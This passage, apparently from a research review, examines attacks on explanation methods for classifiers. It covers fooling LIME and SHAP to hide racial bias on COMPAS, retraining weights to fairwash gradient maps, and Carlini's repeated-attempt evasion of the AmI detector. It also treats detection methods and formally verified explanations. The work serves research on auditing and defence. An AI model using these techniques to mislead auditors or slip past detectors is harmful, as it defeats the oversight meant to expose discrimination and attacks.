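This could be true of some attacks, but a bright cloud on a gradient map doesn't show that it is. In the one-pixel example, the slope changed completely while the evidence for "object" hardly changed. The success of smoothing also counts against the objection, because a strong new pattern in the cloud should still matter after smoothing. A direct test would be to restore the original cloud and see whether the score for "trailer truck" falls, then do the same with the truck.

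The objection is more convincing for the attack by Pesce and Wei, who deliberately add traces of another class. They find a picture of the class the network ranks second and faintly mix some of its most important values into the original. The table shows how much a mixture of 3% new picture and 97% original changed the maps from DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. The change is the total difference between the two maps divided by the total of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

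| Share of the second picture's positively scored values mixed in | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, random noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

The network's confidence in its original label changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on average in all these cases. The attack did little better than noise on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, until it changed many values, but it did at least twice as well as noise on ViT-B16, a vision transformer. With stronger mixtures, the transformer's confidence changed less than ResNet-18's but its maps changed more, so a model with more stable predictions can have less stable explanations.

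*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* tested an attack on three versions of CLIP, using pictures from three datasets. CLIP's own maps score how well each square of a picture matches a phrase. The attack tried to move the high scores to an irrelevant area, such as from a bench to the ground. The overlap between the highest-scoring squares before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, where 1 means no change. The attack therefore moved about a third of the top squares on ImageNet, and far fewer on Flickr30k.

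Small probability changes are weak evidence that CLIP's label is safe. The new attack changed no probability by more than 0.004, but ordinary attacks on two examples in the same paper flipped the label while changing the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The ordinary attacks also moved the maps further, although their limit on the change was 32 times as large. Only the new attack moved the maps without flipping the label.

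Images altered to attack one version of CLIP also had some effect on the others. Overlaps were 0.59 to 0.86 on those versions, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the attacked version. Random noise can also reorder a map, so the higher overlaps are weak evidence that the attack transfers.

### Questions about inputs that never occur

LIME and SHAP don't use the gradient, but they have a different weakness: they rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. For tabular data about people, LIME adds random noise to each value. That noise, or SHAP's replacement values, can easily produce a record of a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in prison. The model's outputs for such records may have little to do with how it treats real people.

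A dishonest owner can exploit this with a model that discriminates on realistic records but not on unrealistic ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida labeled as high or low risk of reoffending. Their model classified realistic records by race alone and used an irrelevant feature that the researchers had invented for records that looked artificial.

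LIME ranked the irrelevant feature above race for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to 0, and the irrelevant feature got 0.42. SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants, or for 67% when the harmless rule used two irrelevant features. Slack and colleagues say SHAP was more resistant because of its sum rule, which tends to spread the attribution over several features.

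The deception had to leave decisions on real records unchanged, and it mostly did. The model built to fool LIME agreed with the race-only rule on every test record, and the one built to fool SHAP agreed on 91%. Success also depended on how well the model detected artificial records, measured by the F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME was not fooled until the score reached about 0.8, when it failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but got worse more gradually.

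Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the COMPAS results and tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP by multiplying their scores for each feature. The combined method identified race more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate declined gradually. LIME alone holds up until about the same F1 score, so the main gain is the slower decline. Multiplying the scores also creates a weakness, because an attack that drives LIME's score for race to zero makes the product zero regardless of SHAP's score. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test an attack designed for the combined method.

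Another option is to compute Shapley values using only realistic replacements for the missing features. Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. Unless the features are independent, the resulting values also differ from those of the usual method and have a somewhat different meaning.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid made-up inputs altogether. They take a record of real inputs and the system's outputs and fit a simple model to it:

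*C*(*x*) ≈ *F*(*G* + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*))

*C*(*x*) is the system's output, *G* is the starting guess before anything is known about the input, and *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) is how much the value of feature *j* should change that guess. For a classifier, *F* turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the program hides features at random, so the model must make reasonable predictions from the rest.

The researchers recreated ten attacks of the kind Slack and colleagues designed, on criminal justice and credit data. Their method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases in all but one experiment. This large improvement makes sense because the attack can't hide the classifier's use of the sensitive feature from an explainer that looks only at decisions about real people.

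However, the method measures how well a feature predicts the output, which may differ from how much the model uses it. A feature the model ignores can get a high score because it usually accompanies one the model uses. In another experiment, Rawal and colleagues removed the correlation between age and diabetes from a medical dataset and trained a model on the altered data. Their method gave age almost no importance, while LIME and SHAP gave it some. Rawal and colleagues count this as a success because they want to learn about diabetes, but LIME and SHAP may have better shown whether the model responds to age.

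### Altered weights

Whoever supplies the model can also change its weights, which affects the explanations of every input at once. Heo, Joo and Moon retrained three ImageNet networks to produce misleading explanation maps while staying accurate (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019). Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2% and top-5 accuracy by about 1%. A buyer who had never seen the original network would be unlikely to notice the change.

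One aim was to make the map highlight the edge of the picture regardless of its content. This worked for 82% to 97% of Grad-CAM maps on 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can depend on the weights, as it should, and still mislead when someone chooses those weights to deceive. A second aim was to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. The swap was clear in VGG19 and nearly complete in ResNet-50, but it failed in DenseNet-121.

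Heo and colleagues report that fooling one method also fools others, but their results are uneven. On less than 6% of images, the networks that made Grad-CAM mark the edge did the same to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network. Comparing several methods might therefore have exposed the manipulation. In a separate example, a model that predicted people's incomes relied heavily on race and sex. Retraining hid this reliance from the model's explanations and left its accuracy essentially the same.

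Retraining could in principle have made the networks really use different features, in which case their new maps would be correct. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, address this with a loan model that makes exactly the same decisions before and after the manipulation. The original score is

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the researchers have rescaled income to a similar size. Now suppose the bank also records taxes, which are always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity without changing any decision:

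0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes

The gradient map now makes gender look unimportant. It correctly describes what would happen to an applicant whose taxes didn't match their income, but no such applicant exists. For an applicant with an income of 1, gradient times input gives +400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. An auditor who knew the tax rule could add the two and recover the original 0.1, which is less than gender's 0.9.

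Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so they lie on a surface whose dimension, *d*, is much smaller than that of the input space, *D*. A model's outputs on that surface determine its slopes only along the surface, and its slopes in all other directions can be almost anything. So for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the data and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared difference of at most *d*/*D*, once the attributions are on a common scale.

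The theorem guarantees that such a classifier exists, and training can find something close to it. On three datasets of small images, the researchers trained networks whose explanation maps showed the number 42, which lowered accuracy by about 0.2%. A single network could do this for gradient saliency, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at once. The 42 also appeared in the maps for test images.

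The proposed remedy keeps only the part of the map that runs along the surface of natural data. The original and altered models then have nearly the same maps, and attacks aimed at the corrected maps work less well. Finding this surface is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and the researchers expect ImageNet to be challenging and take a lot of computation.

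This remedy is poorly suited to pictures with attacked labels if the attack moves them off the surface of natural data, because the corrected map then leaves out the directions that changed the label. The method in *Rule of Thumb* has a similar limit. It learns what each feature value means from ordinary inputs, so it would have little information about a patch that appears in none of them.

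## Using explanations to detect attacked inputs

Explanations could help defend a classifier even if nobody can tell from them why a label is wrong, as long as attacked inputs get explanations that clean inputs rarely get. A detector computes the explanation for a new input, compares it with the explanations that clean inputs usually get, and flags the input if the difference is too large. It has to use other clean inputs for the comparison because nobody outside an experiment has the clean version of an attacked input.

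Noppel and Wressnegger think explanations could become an effective tool against attacks if attackers couldn't manipulate them. But they also note that protection against one kind of attacker may conflict with protection against another. Suppose an explanation method came with this guarantee:

difference between explanations ≤ *K* × difference between inputs

A small enough *K* would prevent an attacker from substantially changing the map through tiny input changes that leave the label the same. However, if a barely visible attack changed the label, the attacked image would also get almost the same map as the original, so a detector would have little difference to detect. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a weaker guarantee that covers only pairs of inputs with the same label, so the map could still change when the label does.

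### Neurons for eyes and noses

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector for VGG-Face, a network that recognises people. One of their attacked photographs shows the actress Isla Fisher, and the network labels it as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth have hardly changed, so the researchers reason that the wrong label must come from neurons that don't correspond to features people recognise. Their detector, AmI, looks for such cases as follows:

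1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and list the neurons whose values change by more than the median for their layer.
2. Paste the original nose into photographs of other people, and list the neurons whose values change by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons on both lists. Do the same for the mouth and each eye.
4. Make a second copy of the network that raises the values of these neurons and lowers large values of the others.
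5. Run each new photograph through both copies, and flag it if the labels differ.

Step 2 is there because a neuron that reacts to a new nose may react to many other things as well. Using both lists left fewer than 20 neurons per facial feature in any layer, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096. The second copy replaces the value *v* of each of these neurons with

1.15*v* + (1 − *e*^(−(*v* − min)/(βσ))) × *v*

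where σ is the standard deviation of these neurons' values and β controls the strength of the boost. Tao and colleagues give β as 60. A neuron one standard deviation above the minimum then has its value multiplied by 1.17. With β at 5, the factor would be 1.33. The differences build up because the program applies the formula in layer after layer.

The researchers tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked photographs for each. AmI caught 94% on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector, reduces the colours in a picture, smooths it and checks whether the label changes. It caught 55% of the attacked photographs and wrongly flagged 23.32% of the clean ones.

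Most of AmI's success came from weakening the other neurons. Weakening alone caught 89% of attacked pictures on average, with 7.87% false alarms, while strengthening alone caught 8% and 19% of the photographs in the two patch tests. Another possible explanation for these results is that the labels of attacked pictures are fragile, so many kinds of disturbance would change them, even ones unrelated to noses. Comparing AmI with a version that weakens randomly chosen neurons would help test this.

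### An attacker who tries again

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) describes an attack that reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, below its false alarm rate. Carlini picked a wrong label at random and, without taking AmI into account, altered the photograph until the original network gave that label with high confidence. If the second copy of the network gave the same wrong label, the attack had succeeded. Otherwise Carlini started again with another label. This worked for every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts.

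The two sets of results can be reconciled. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 3% got past the detector. AmI could therefore catch about 97% of single attempts and still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker would need a way to find out which attempts AmI flags, such as running a copy of it. They would also have to accept whichever wrong label works, so the result doesn't show that someone could easily pass as a particular person. Carlini expects an attack designed against AmI to need far fewer attempts.

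The high confidence may also have helped the attack. If AmI mainly detects fragile labels, it should do worse when the attacker pushes the picture well past the boundary between two labels.

Carlini also complains that Tao and colleagues never said what kind of attacker AmI was supposed to stop. They later told Carlini that no input value was meant to change by more than 0.01, about a third of the limit in most other work. Carlini's attack stayed within the 0.01 limit.

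### Retuning the detector

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran the released code and got much lower detection rates at the default setting. They then adjusted β separately for each attack until they reproduced the published figures.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that gives the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, target is the first label in the list | 97% | 19% | 8 |
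| Patch, target is the label after the correct one | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Patterned glasses, first label | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Patterned glasses, next label | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| The same method in many small steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

They conclude that the published rates came from tuning β. That's possible, but it isn't hard to match a single percentage when β can be adjusted for every attack. The software may also have contributed to the gap. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, a longer version of the study, Ma and Ye (2025) report that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the programming framework, although they show at most six images for each combination. Whatever caused the gap, the right-hand column doesn't help someone running the detector, who has to choose β before knowing which attack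 is coming.

Ma and Ye also tried to repeat Carlini's attack. Most of the 6,705 images they generated with the same algorithm failed to fool VGG-Face. The table lists the results for the default setting, which covered 4,264 images, and for β = 5.

| Original network | Second copy | Flagged? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Wrong | Yes | 10 | 4,948 |
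| Wrong | Correct | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | No | 3 | 0 |

At the default setting, AmI missed three images that had fooled the original network. With β at 5, it flagged all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate. But it also flagged 92% of the images that the original network had labelled correctly (4,948 of 5,385). The second copy gave the right label for only 437 of the 6,705 images. The output of a network that is nearly always wrong will differ from almost any label, so a difference is little evidence of an attack.

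The 4,948 images were produced by failed attacks, and a security team might want them flagged. The false alarm rate on clean photographs could therefore be lower than 92%, though probably not low enough for a usable detector.

Ma and colleagues object that Carlini counted only missed attacks. That would be a fair criticism if he had been estimating a detection rate for typical attacks, but he was testing whether an attacker could reliably get past AmI, which means looking for missed attacks. Catching three old images with a new setting doesn't rebut his result either, because the attacker would run the search again against the new setting.

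### False alarms and informed attackers

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Even a moderate false alarm rate can make a detector useless when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have altered one photograph in 1,000 and AmI performs as Tao and colleagues reported. Out of 100,000 photographs, it would catch 94 of the 100 attacked ones and wrongly flag about 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the photographs it flagged would have been attacked.

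Tests also have to include attackers who know about the detector. These attackers can try to keep the explanation normal, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that explanation maps of attacked inputs can closely match those of clean ones. Carlini's method is cruder but requires even less knowledge, since the attacker only has to see the detector's outputs, not understand how it calculates them. Carlini warns that it is exceptionally easy to fool oneself in such evaluations, and asks researchers to find out why attacks fail before they call a defence effective.

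### Spread-out attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, use one of the simplest attribution methods, called leave-one-out. It sets one input value at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with *xᵢ* set to 0)

These attributions tended to be more spread out for attacked pictures than for clean ones. Yang and colleagues measure the spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They suggest that attacks push pictures into unstable regions, where small changes have large effects on the output. This fits the idea that attacked labels are often fragile.

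An attacker can avoid such regions by aiming for high confidence in the wrong label. The researchers therefore also compute attributions for neurons in the middle of the network, where they expect some uncertainty to remain, and train a simple classifier on all the spreads. For most attacks on small images, this classifier caught over 95% of the attacked images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

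Performance was much more uneven when the attacker's confidence varied. For the table below, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on attacks with mixed confidence and again allowed 10% false alarms. The first attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the second takes many small steps within a fixed limit.

| Confidence in the wrong label | Smallest-change attack caught | Many-step attack caught |
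|---|---|---|
| Low | 34% | 33% |
| Mixed | 59% | 84% |
| High | 97% | 99% |

An attacker who knew these figures would choose low confidence. The detector's performance also varied on attacks it hadn't seen. After training on only the smallest-change attack, it caught 99% of the pictures from three other attacks, but only 65% from the many-step attack and 37% from the fast gradient sign method. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector because an attacker could fool it and the classifier together, but they don't report testing their own method against such an attack.

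Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computation because it runs the network once for each value in the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 3,072 runs. An ImageNet picture would need 150,528, unless the method masked whole regions at once.

### SHAP patterns

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, applied SHAP to the neurons in the layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, this layer has 64 neurons and there are ten classes, so each image gets 640 attributions. They trained a second network to detect attacked images from these attributions.

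The detector's AUC, where 1 is perfect, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. It scored 0.965 and 0.973 on attacks left out of its training, so it seems to have learned more than the quirks of particular attacks.

Fidel and colleagues explain this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit useful but brittle features. In one example, an attack made the network label a car "cat", and the resulting attributions kept part of the pattern typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues call their interpretation speculative, and a single example gives it little support.

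The paper leaves attackers who know about the detector to future work. It notes that such attacks aren't trivial because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow its gradient. That would slow down some attackers, but it wouldn't stop one who makes many attacked pictures and keeps those that get past the detector.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a classifier that labels network traffic from connected household and industrial devices as harmless or malicious. The researchers compute SHAP values for 39 features of the traffic and use the values from clean records to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar patterns badly, so the detector flags any record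 with a large rebuilding error. Unlike the two detectors from 2019, it needs no attacked examples for training.

The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 clean records. It missed 52 of 10,000 records attacked with the fast gradient sign method, none from the many-step attack and 96 from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes. A comparison model that used adversarial training missed 1,023, 790 and 3,351, respectively. If one record in 1,000 were attacked, just under 20% of the new detector's alarms would be real, compared with 1% of AmI's.

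These results warrant caution. The attacks could alter all the features, including ones that record whether a message uses a particular protocol. A small numerical change to such a feature may produce a value that never occurs in real traffic, which would make the attack easy to detect even without SHAP. The published SHAP averages for two different attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, are also identical for all 39 features, which is probably due to an error. Finally, the attacker knows everything about the traffic classifier but does not try to evade the detector.

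### A guarantee for altered words

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, deal directly with attackers who try to keep the explanation unchanged. Their method works for a special kind of classifier that takes a vote. It shows an ordinary model many random selections of, say, three words from a text, collects a label for each selection, and outputs the label with the most votes. The attribution of word *i* is

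αᵢ = (1/*d*) × (share of the selections containing word *i* that voted for the winning label)

where *d* is the number of words. The attributions add up to the winning label's share of all votes, so they obey a sum rule. They also cost almost nothing, because the classifier has already collected the votes. Running SHAP or LIME on such a classifier could take over a million runs of the ordinary model, since each of 1,000 altered texts would need its own 1,000 votes.

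A made-up example shows why an attacker has trouble hiding. A classifier labels a ten-word text by taking a vote from each selection of three words. The label "harmful" gets 60% of the votes and "harmless" gets 40%. An attacker then replaces one word, which appears in 30% of the selections. The other 70% are unchanged and their votes stay the same, so any new votes for "harmless" must come from selections that contain the replaced word.

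Suppose "harmless" had 40% of the votes both among selections containing the new word and among those without it, and the attacker then wins every selection containing the word. "Harmless" now has 28% + 30% = 58% of the votes and becomes the label. The new word's attribution is 0.10, the highest possible, while the other nine words average about 0.053. To win the vote with this word, the attacker has to raise its attribution.

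Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes the label by altering a limited number of features, the features ranked highest in the explanation must include at least a certain number of the altered ones. They describe this guarantee as the first proven protection against attacks that change the label and try to preserve the explanation.

The guarantee covers only classifiers that vote in this way. The method suits attacks on a few words better than faint changes to a whole picture, where every selection would contain altered pixels. It doesn't show whether an attack has happened, since a clean text also has highest-ranked words, but it gives an investigator who already suspects an attack a short list of words to check.

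### When people can notice an error

In many systems, the detector is a person who looks at the input, the label and the explanation. Vadillo and colleagues reason about when this person could notice that something is wrong, but they don't report experiments with people. The table lists the main cases.

| Situation | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can step in before the label takes effect | A self-driving car | Only a wrong label |
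| The user has no expertise | A bank with secret lending criteria | Almost any attack will do |
| The user has some expertise and relies on the model for the rest | A difficult medical diagnosis | An explanation that fits what the user can see, or fits the label |
| The user knows part of the subject | Someone who can recognise a reptile but not its species | A label and explanation that agree with the part the user knows |
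| The user is an expert | A picture with two objects, or a text with two readings | An ambiguous explanation that is reasonable for the wrong label |
| The explanation matters more than the label | Predicting why a machine will fail | A wrong explanation, even with a correct label |

Almost anyone can tell a bulldog from a soccer ball. They would reject the wrong label without looking at an explanation map, and no map could persuade them to accept it. Explanations can help or mislead users who aren't sure of the answer.

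Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack that exploits experts' mistakes. When a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have diagnosed correctly, the attacker alters the scan so that the model gives the same wrong diagnosis. The model's output then confirms the doctor's mistake, whereas a disagreement might have made the doctor look again.

Two controlled studies suggest that attribution heatmaps are little help to people deciding whether a label is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested 320 ordinary users and 11 experts on natural and attacked images in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021). Participants saw a picture with the classifier's label, and some also saw a heatmap. Overall, the heatmaps were no more useful than a few similar pictures from the training data. On dog breeds, where people are less sure of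 the answer, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made participants trust the labels even when the labels were wrong, and they weren't distinct enough for participants to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. This agrees with the dog-breed experiment of Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who saw explanation maps didn't reject a flawed model. Neither study used explanations that an attacker had designed to mislead people, and participants would probably do worse with those.

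## Explanations proved from the model

An attribution map doesn't guarantee how a model would behave if part of the input changed. A sufficient reason does, although it only lists features and doesn't score them. It is a set *S* of features that, held at their current values, guarantees the label whatever the other features are. For an input *v* with label *c*, every possible input *x* must satisfy this condition:

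if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, then the label of *x* is *c*

The whole input is always a sufficient reason, because fixing every feature leaves only one input, and its label is *c*. But this reason is uninformative, so researchers look for a minimal reason, which stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) calls a minimal reason an abductive explanation, though others use the term for any sufficient reason. A minimal reason isn't always the smallest. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the first bit is 1, or if the second and third both are. For the input (1,1,1), the first bit alone is a minimal reason, and so are the second and third together.

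Sufficient reasons can disagree sharply with attributions. In an example from Marques-Silva, a model outputs ½ whenever the first of its three features is 1, so for the input (1,1,2), the first feature alone is a sufficient reason. However, the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third. Marques-Silva considers such results misleading. But Shapley values have a different purpose from sufficient reasons. They divide the difference between ½ and the model's average output of 13/16 among the features. Fixing the first feature raises the average output in some orderings of the features and lowers it in others. These effects cancel out, so its Shapley value is zero even though the feature is relevant.

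### How a solver checks a reason

Nobody can try every possible image, so researchers turn the question into a formula. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) builds it from the network's equations, the permitted range of each feature, and the condition that some other class scores higher than *c*. To test a set *S*, researchers add the condition that its features keep their current values, and a solver searches for an input that meets all these conditions. *S* is a sufficient reason if the solver proves that no such input exists, and isn't if the solver finds one.

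The simplest way to find a minimal reason starts with the whole input fixed and frees one feature at a time. If the solver then finds an input with a different label, the program fixes that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be freed now can't be freed later, when more of the others can vary. Freeing the features in a different order may lead to a different minimal reason.

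### A forged bit

Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three input bits are 1. The original input is (1,0,0), which gets 0. An attacker flips the second bit, and the new input, (1,1,0), gets 1. The search for a minimal reason for the new label starts with all three bits fixed.

| Bit freed | Possible inputs | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 1, 1 | Stays free |
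| First | (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Fixed again |
| Second | (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Fixed again |

The minimal reason is "the first and second bits are 1". The proof is correct, since the model outputs 1 for every input that starts with two 1s, but the reason relies on the forged second bit. The formula describes only the model, so it can't show whether that bit should have been 1. The reason helps explain what caused the label but doesn't justify it, and evidence that the label is right has to come from elsewhere.

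Still, every sufficient reason for the attacker's label must include at least one altered feature. If a reason included none, all the altered features could be restored to their original values without changing the label. But the original input had a different label. For the bulldog photograph, any sufficient reason for "soccer ball" must therefore include at least one pixel from the patch, even if the patch is modified, as Subramanya and colleagues' patches were, to avoid most of the heat in a Grad-CAM map.

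Knowing that the reason contains an altered pixel doesn't identify which pixels were altered, because the reason may also contain many untouched ones. If an attack changes every pixel slightly, an investigator learns nothing new, since any set of pixels then includes an altered one.

The input (1,1,1) shows why the search has to keep track of which features are already free. Flipping any one bit leaves the label at 1, so each bit seems irrelevant when tested alone, but flipping two changes the label. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn that a program can't safely free several features just because each passed its own test.

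The three-bit model is also monotone, which means changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the output. This makes reasons much easier to find, even for someone who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. To test whether the second bit of (1,1,0) can be freed, we only need to try (1,0,0), the worst case. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic method that needs only *n* queries for a monotone function of *n* bits. For arbitrary functions, the paper proves that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of bits a reason may need. With *k* = 50, 2ᵏ is about 10¹⁵. Someone who can only query the model therefore has little hope of proving a long reason in general.

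### Reasons and counterexamples

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved a close connection between the two ideas in their title. They define an explanation of a label as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it, without reference to a particular input. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other label. For the three-bit model and the label 1, the sets are:

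| Explanations of 1 | Counterexamples to 1 |
|---|---|
| First and second bits are 1 | First and second bits are 0 |
| First and third bits are 1 | First and third bits are 0 |
| Second and third bits are 1 | Second and third bits are 0 |

Two sets break each other if they require different values for the same feature. The theorem is that every explanation of a label breaks every counterexample to it. Otherwise, one input could match both sets, and the model would have to give it two different labels. In the table, any explanation and any counterexample require different values for at least one bit.

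The theorem also gives a way to compute one list from the other. The explanations are the consistent sets of values that break every counterexample but no longer do so if any value is removed. "The first bit is 1" breaks the first two counterexamples but not the third, so it needs the second or third bit as well.

An adversarial example comes from the counterexample that requires the fewest changes to a given input. From (1,1,0), setting the second bit to 0 satisfies the condition "second and third bits are 0" and gives the true input, (1,0,0). Setting the first bit to 0 also takes one change, but gives (0,1,0) instead. The duality therefore can't identify the true input. With only two labels, a counterexample to the right label is also an explanation of the wrong one, and the logic treats both labels the same way.

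Ignatiev and colleagues tested the duality on small networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s in black-and-white images. They let a chosen patch of pixels vary and fixed the rest. For one "5", the patch had 20 pixels, and any single black pixel among them guaranteed the label, which gives 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, which changed the label to "6". All 20 explanations are correct and equally short, but someone who saw only one of them might think its pixel was especially important.

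### Reasons within a neighbourhood

Guaranteeing a label for every value of the free features is very demanding. If half of a photograph is free, the label must stay the same even when that half is random noise. Marques-Silva notes the criticism that many of these inputs are unrealistic, and describes a remedy that first learns which combinations of values can occur.

Another option is to consider only inputs close to the actual one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds the condition ‖*x* − *v*‖ ≤ ε to the definition. In its example, a model outputs 1 when 0 < *x*₁ < 2 and 4*x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ + *x*₃, and the input is (1,1,1). If the free features can take any value, all three have to be fixed. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing *x*₁ is enough, because 4*x*₁ is then 4 and *x*₂ + *x*₃ can't exceed 3.

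Checking such a reason means determining whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε when only the free features may change. Robustness tools already do this, so researchers can use them to find explanations with at most about one query per feature. The tool has to prove that no such example exists, and an attack that fails to find one isn't proof. The duality between reasons and counterexamples also holds within the neighbourhood.

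If the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, the minimal reason is the empty set. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) treats this as a special case of the duality. This case matters for attacked images because an attacker may push an image far past the boundary between two labels. The classifier might then give the wrong label everywhere in a small neighbourhood of that image, and the minimal reason would be empty. The guarantee that a reason includes an altered pixel applies only if the neighbourhood is large enough to contain the original image. A patch can change its pixels by almost their full range, so ε would have to be almost as large as that range.

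### How far the methods scale

According to Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), exact methods could handle networks with at most a few tens of non-linear units. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) reports results for much larger networks. The table gives averages for its method on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The limit in the table is the most any pixel value may change, on a scale of 0 to 1.

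| Network | Non-linear units | Images | Limit | Pixels in reason | Undecided pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 20 | 100 MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | not reported | 21 seconds |
| Larger fully connected | 100 | 100 MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | not reported | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 10 MNIST | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| 3-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 10 CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 462 | 252 | 19 minutes |
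| 7-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 3 MNIST | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 3 CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 109 minutes |

The limit also changes from row to row, so the longer reasons aren't due to network size alone. But a reason that covers 58% of a digit, as on the largest network, is hard to use as an explanation. The last two rows are averages over only three images each.

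Pixels are left undecided when the verifier runs out of time. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the winning class's lead over its rivals across all permitted inputs. If the bound is positive, no permitted input changes the label. If not, the verifier picks a unit and calculates new bounds for the cases where that unit is on and where it is off. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the verifier stops after a set time, which was 60 seconds per query for the convolutional networks.

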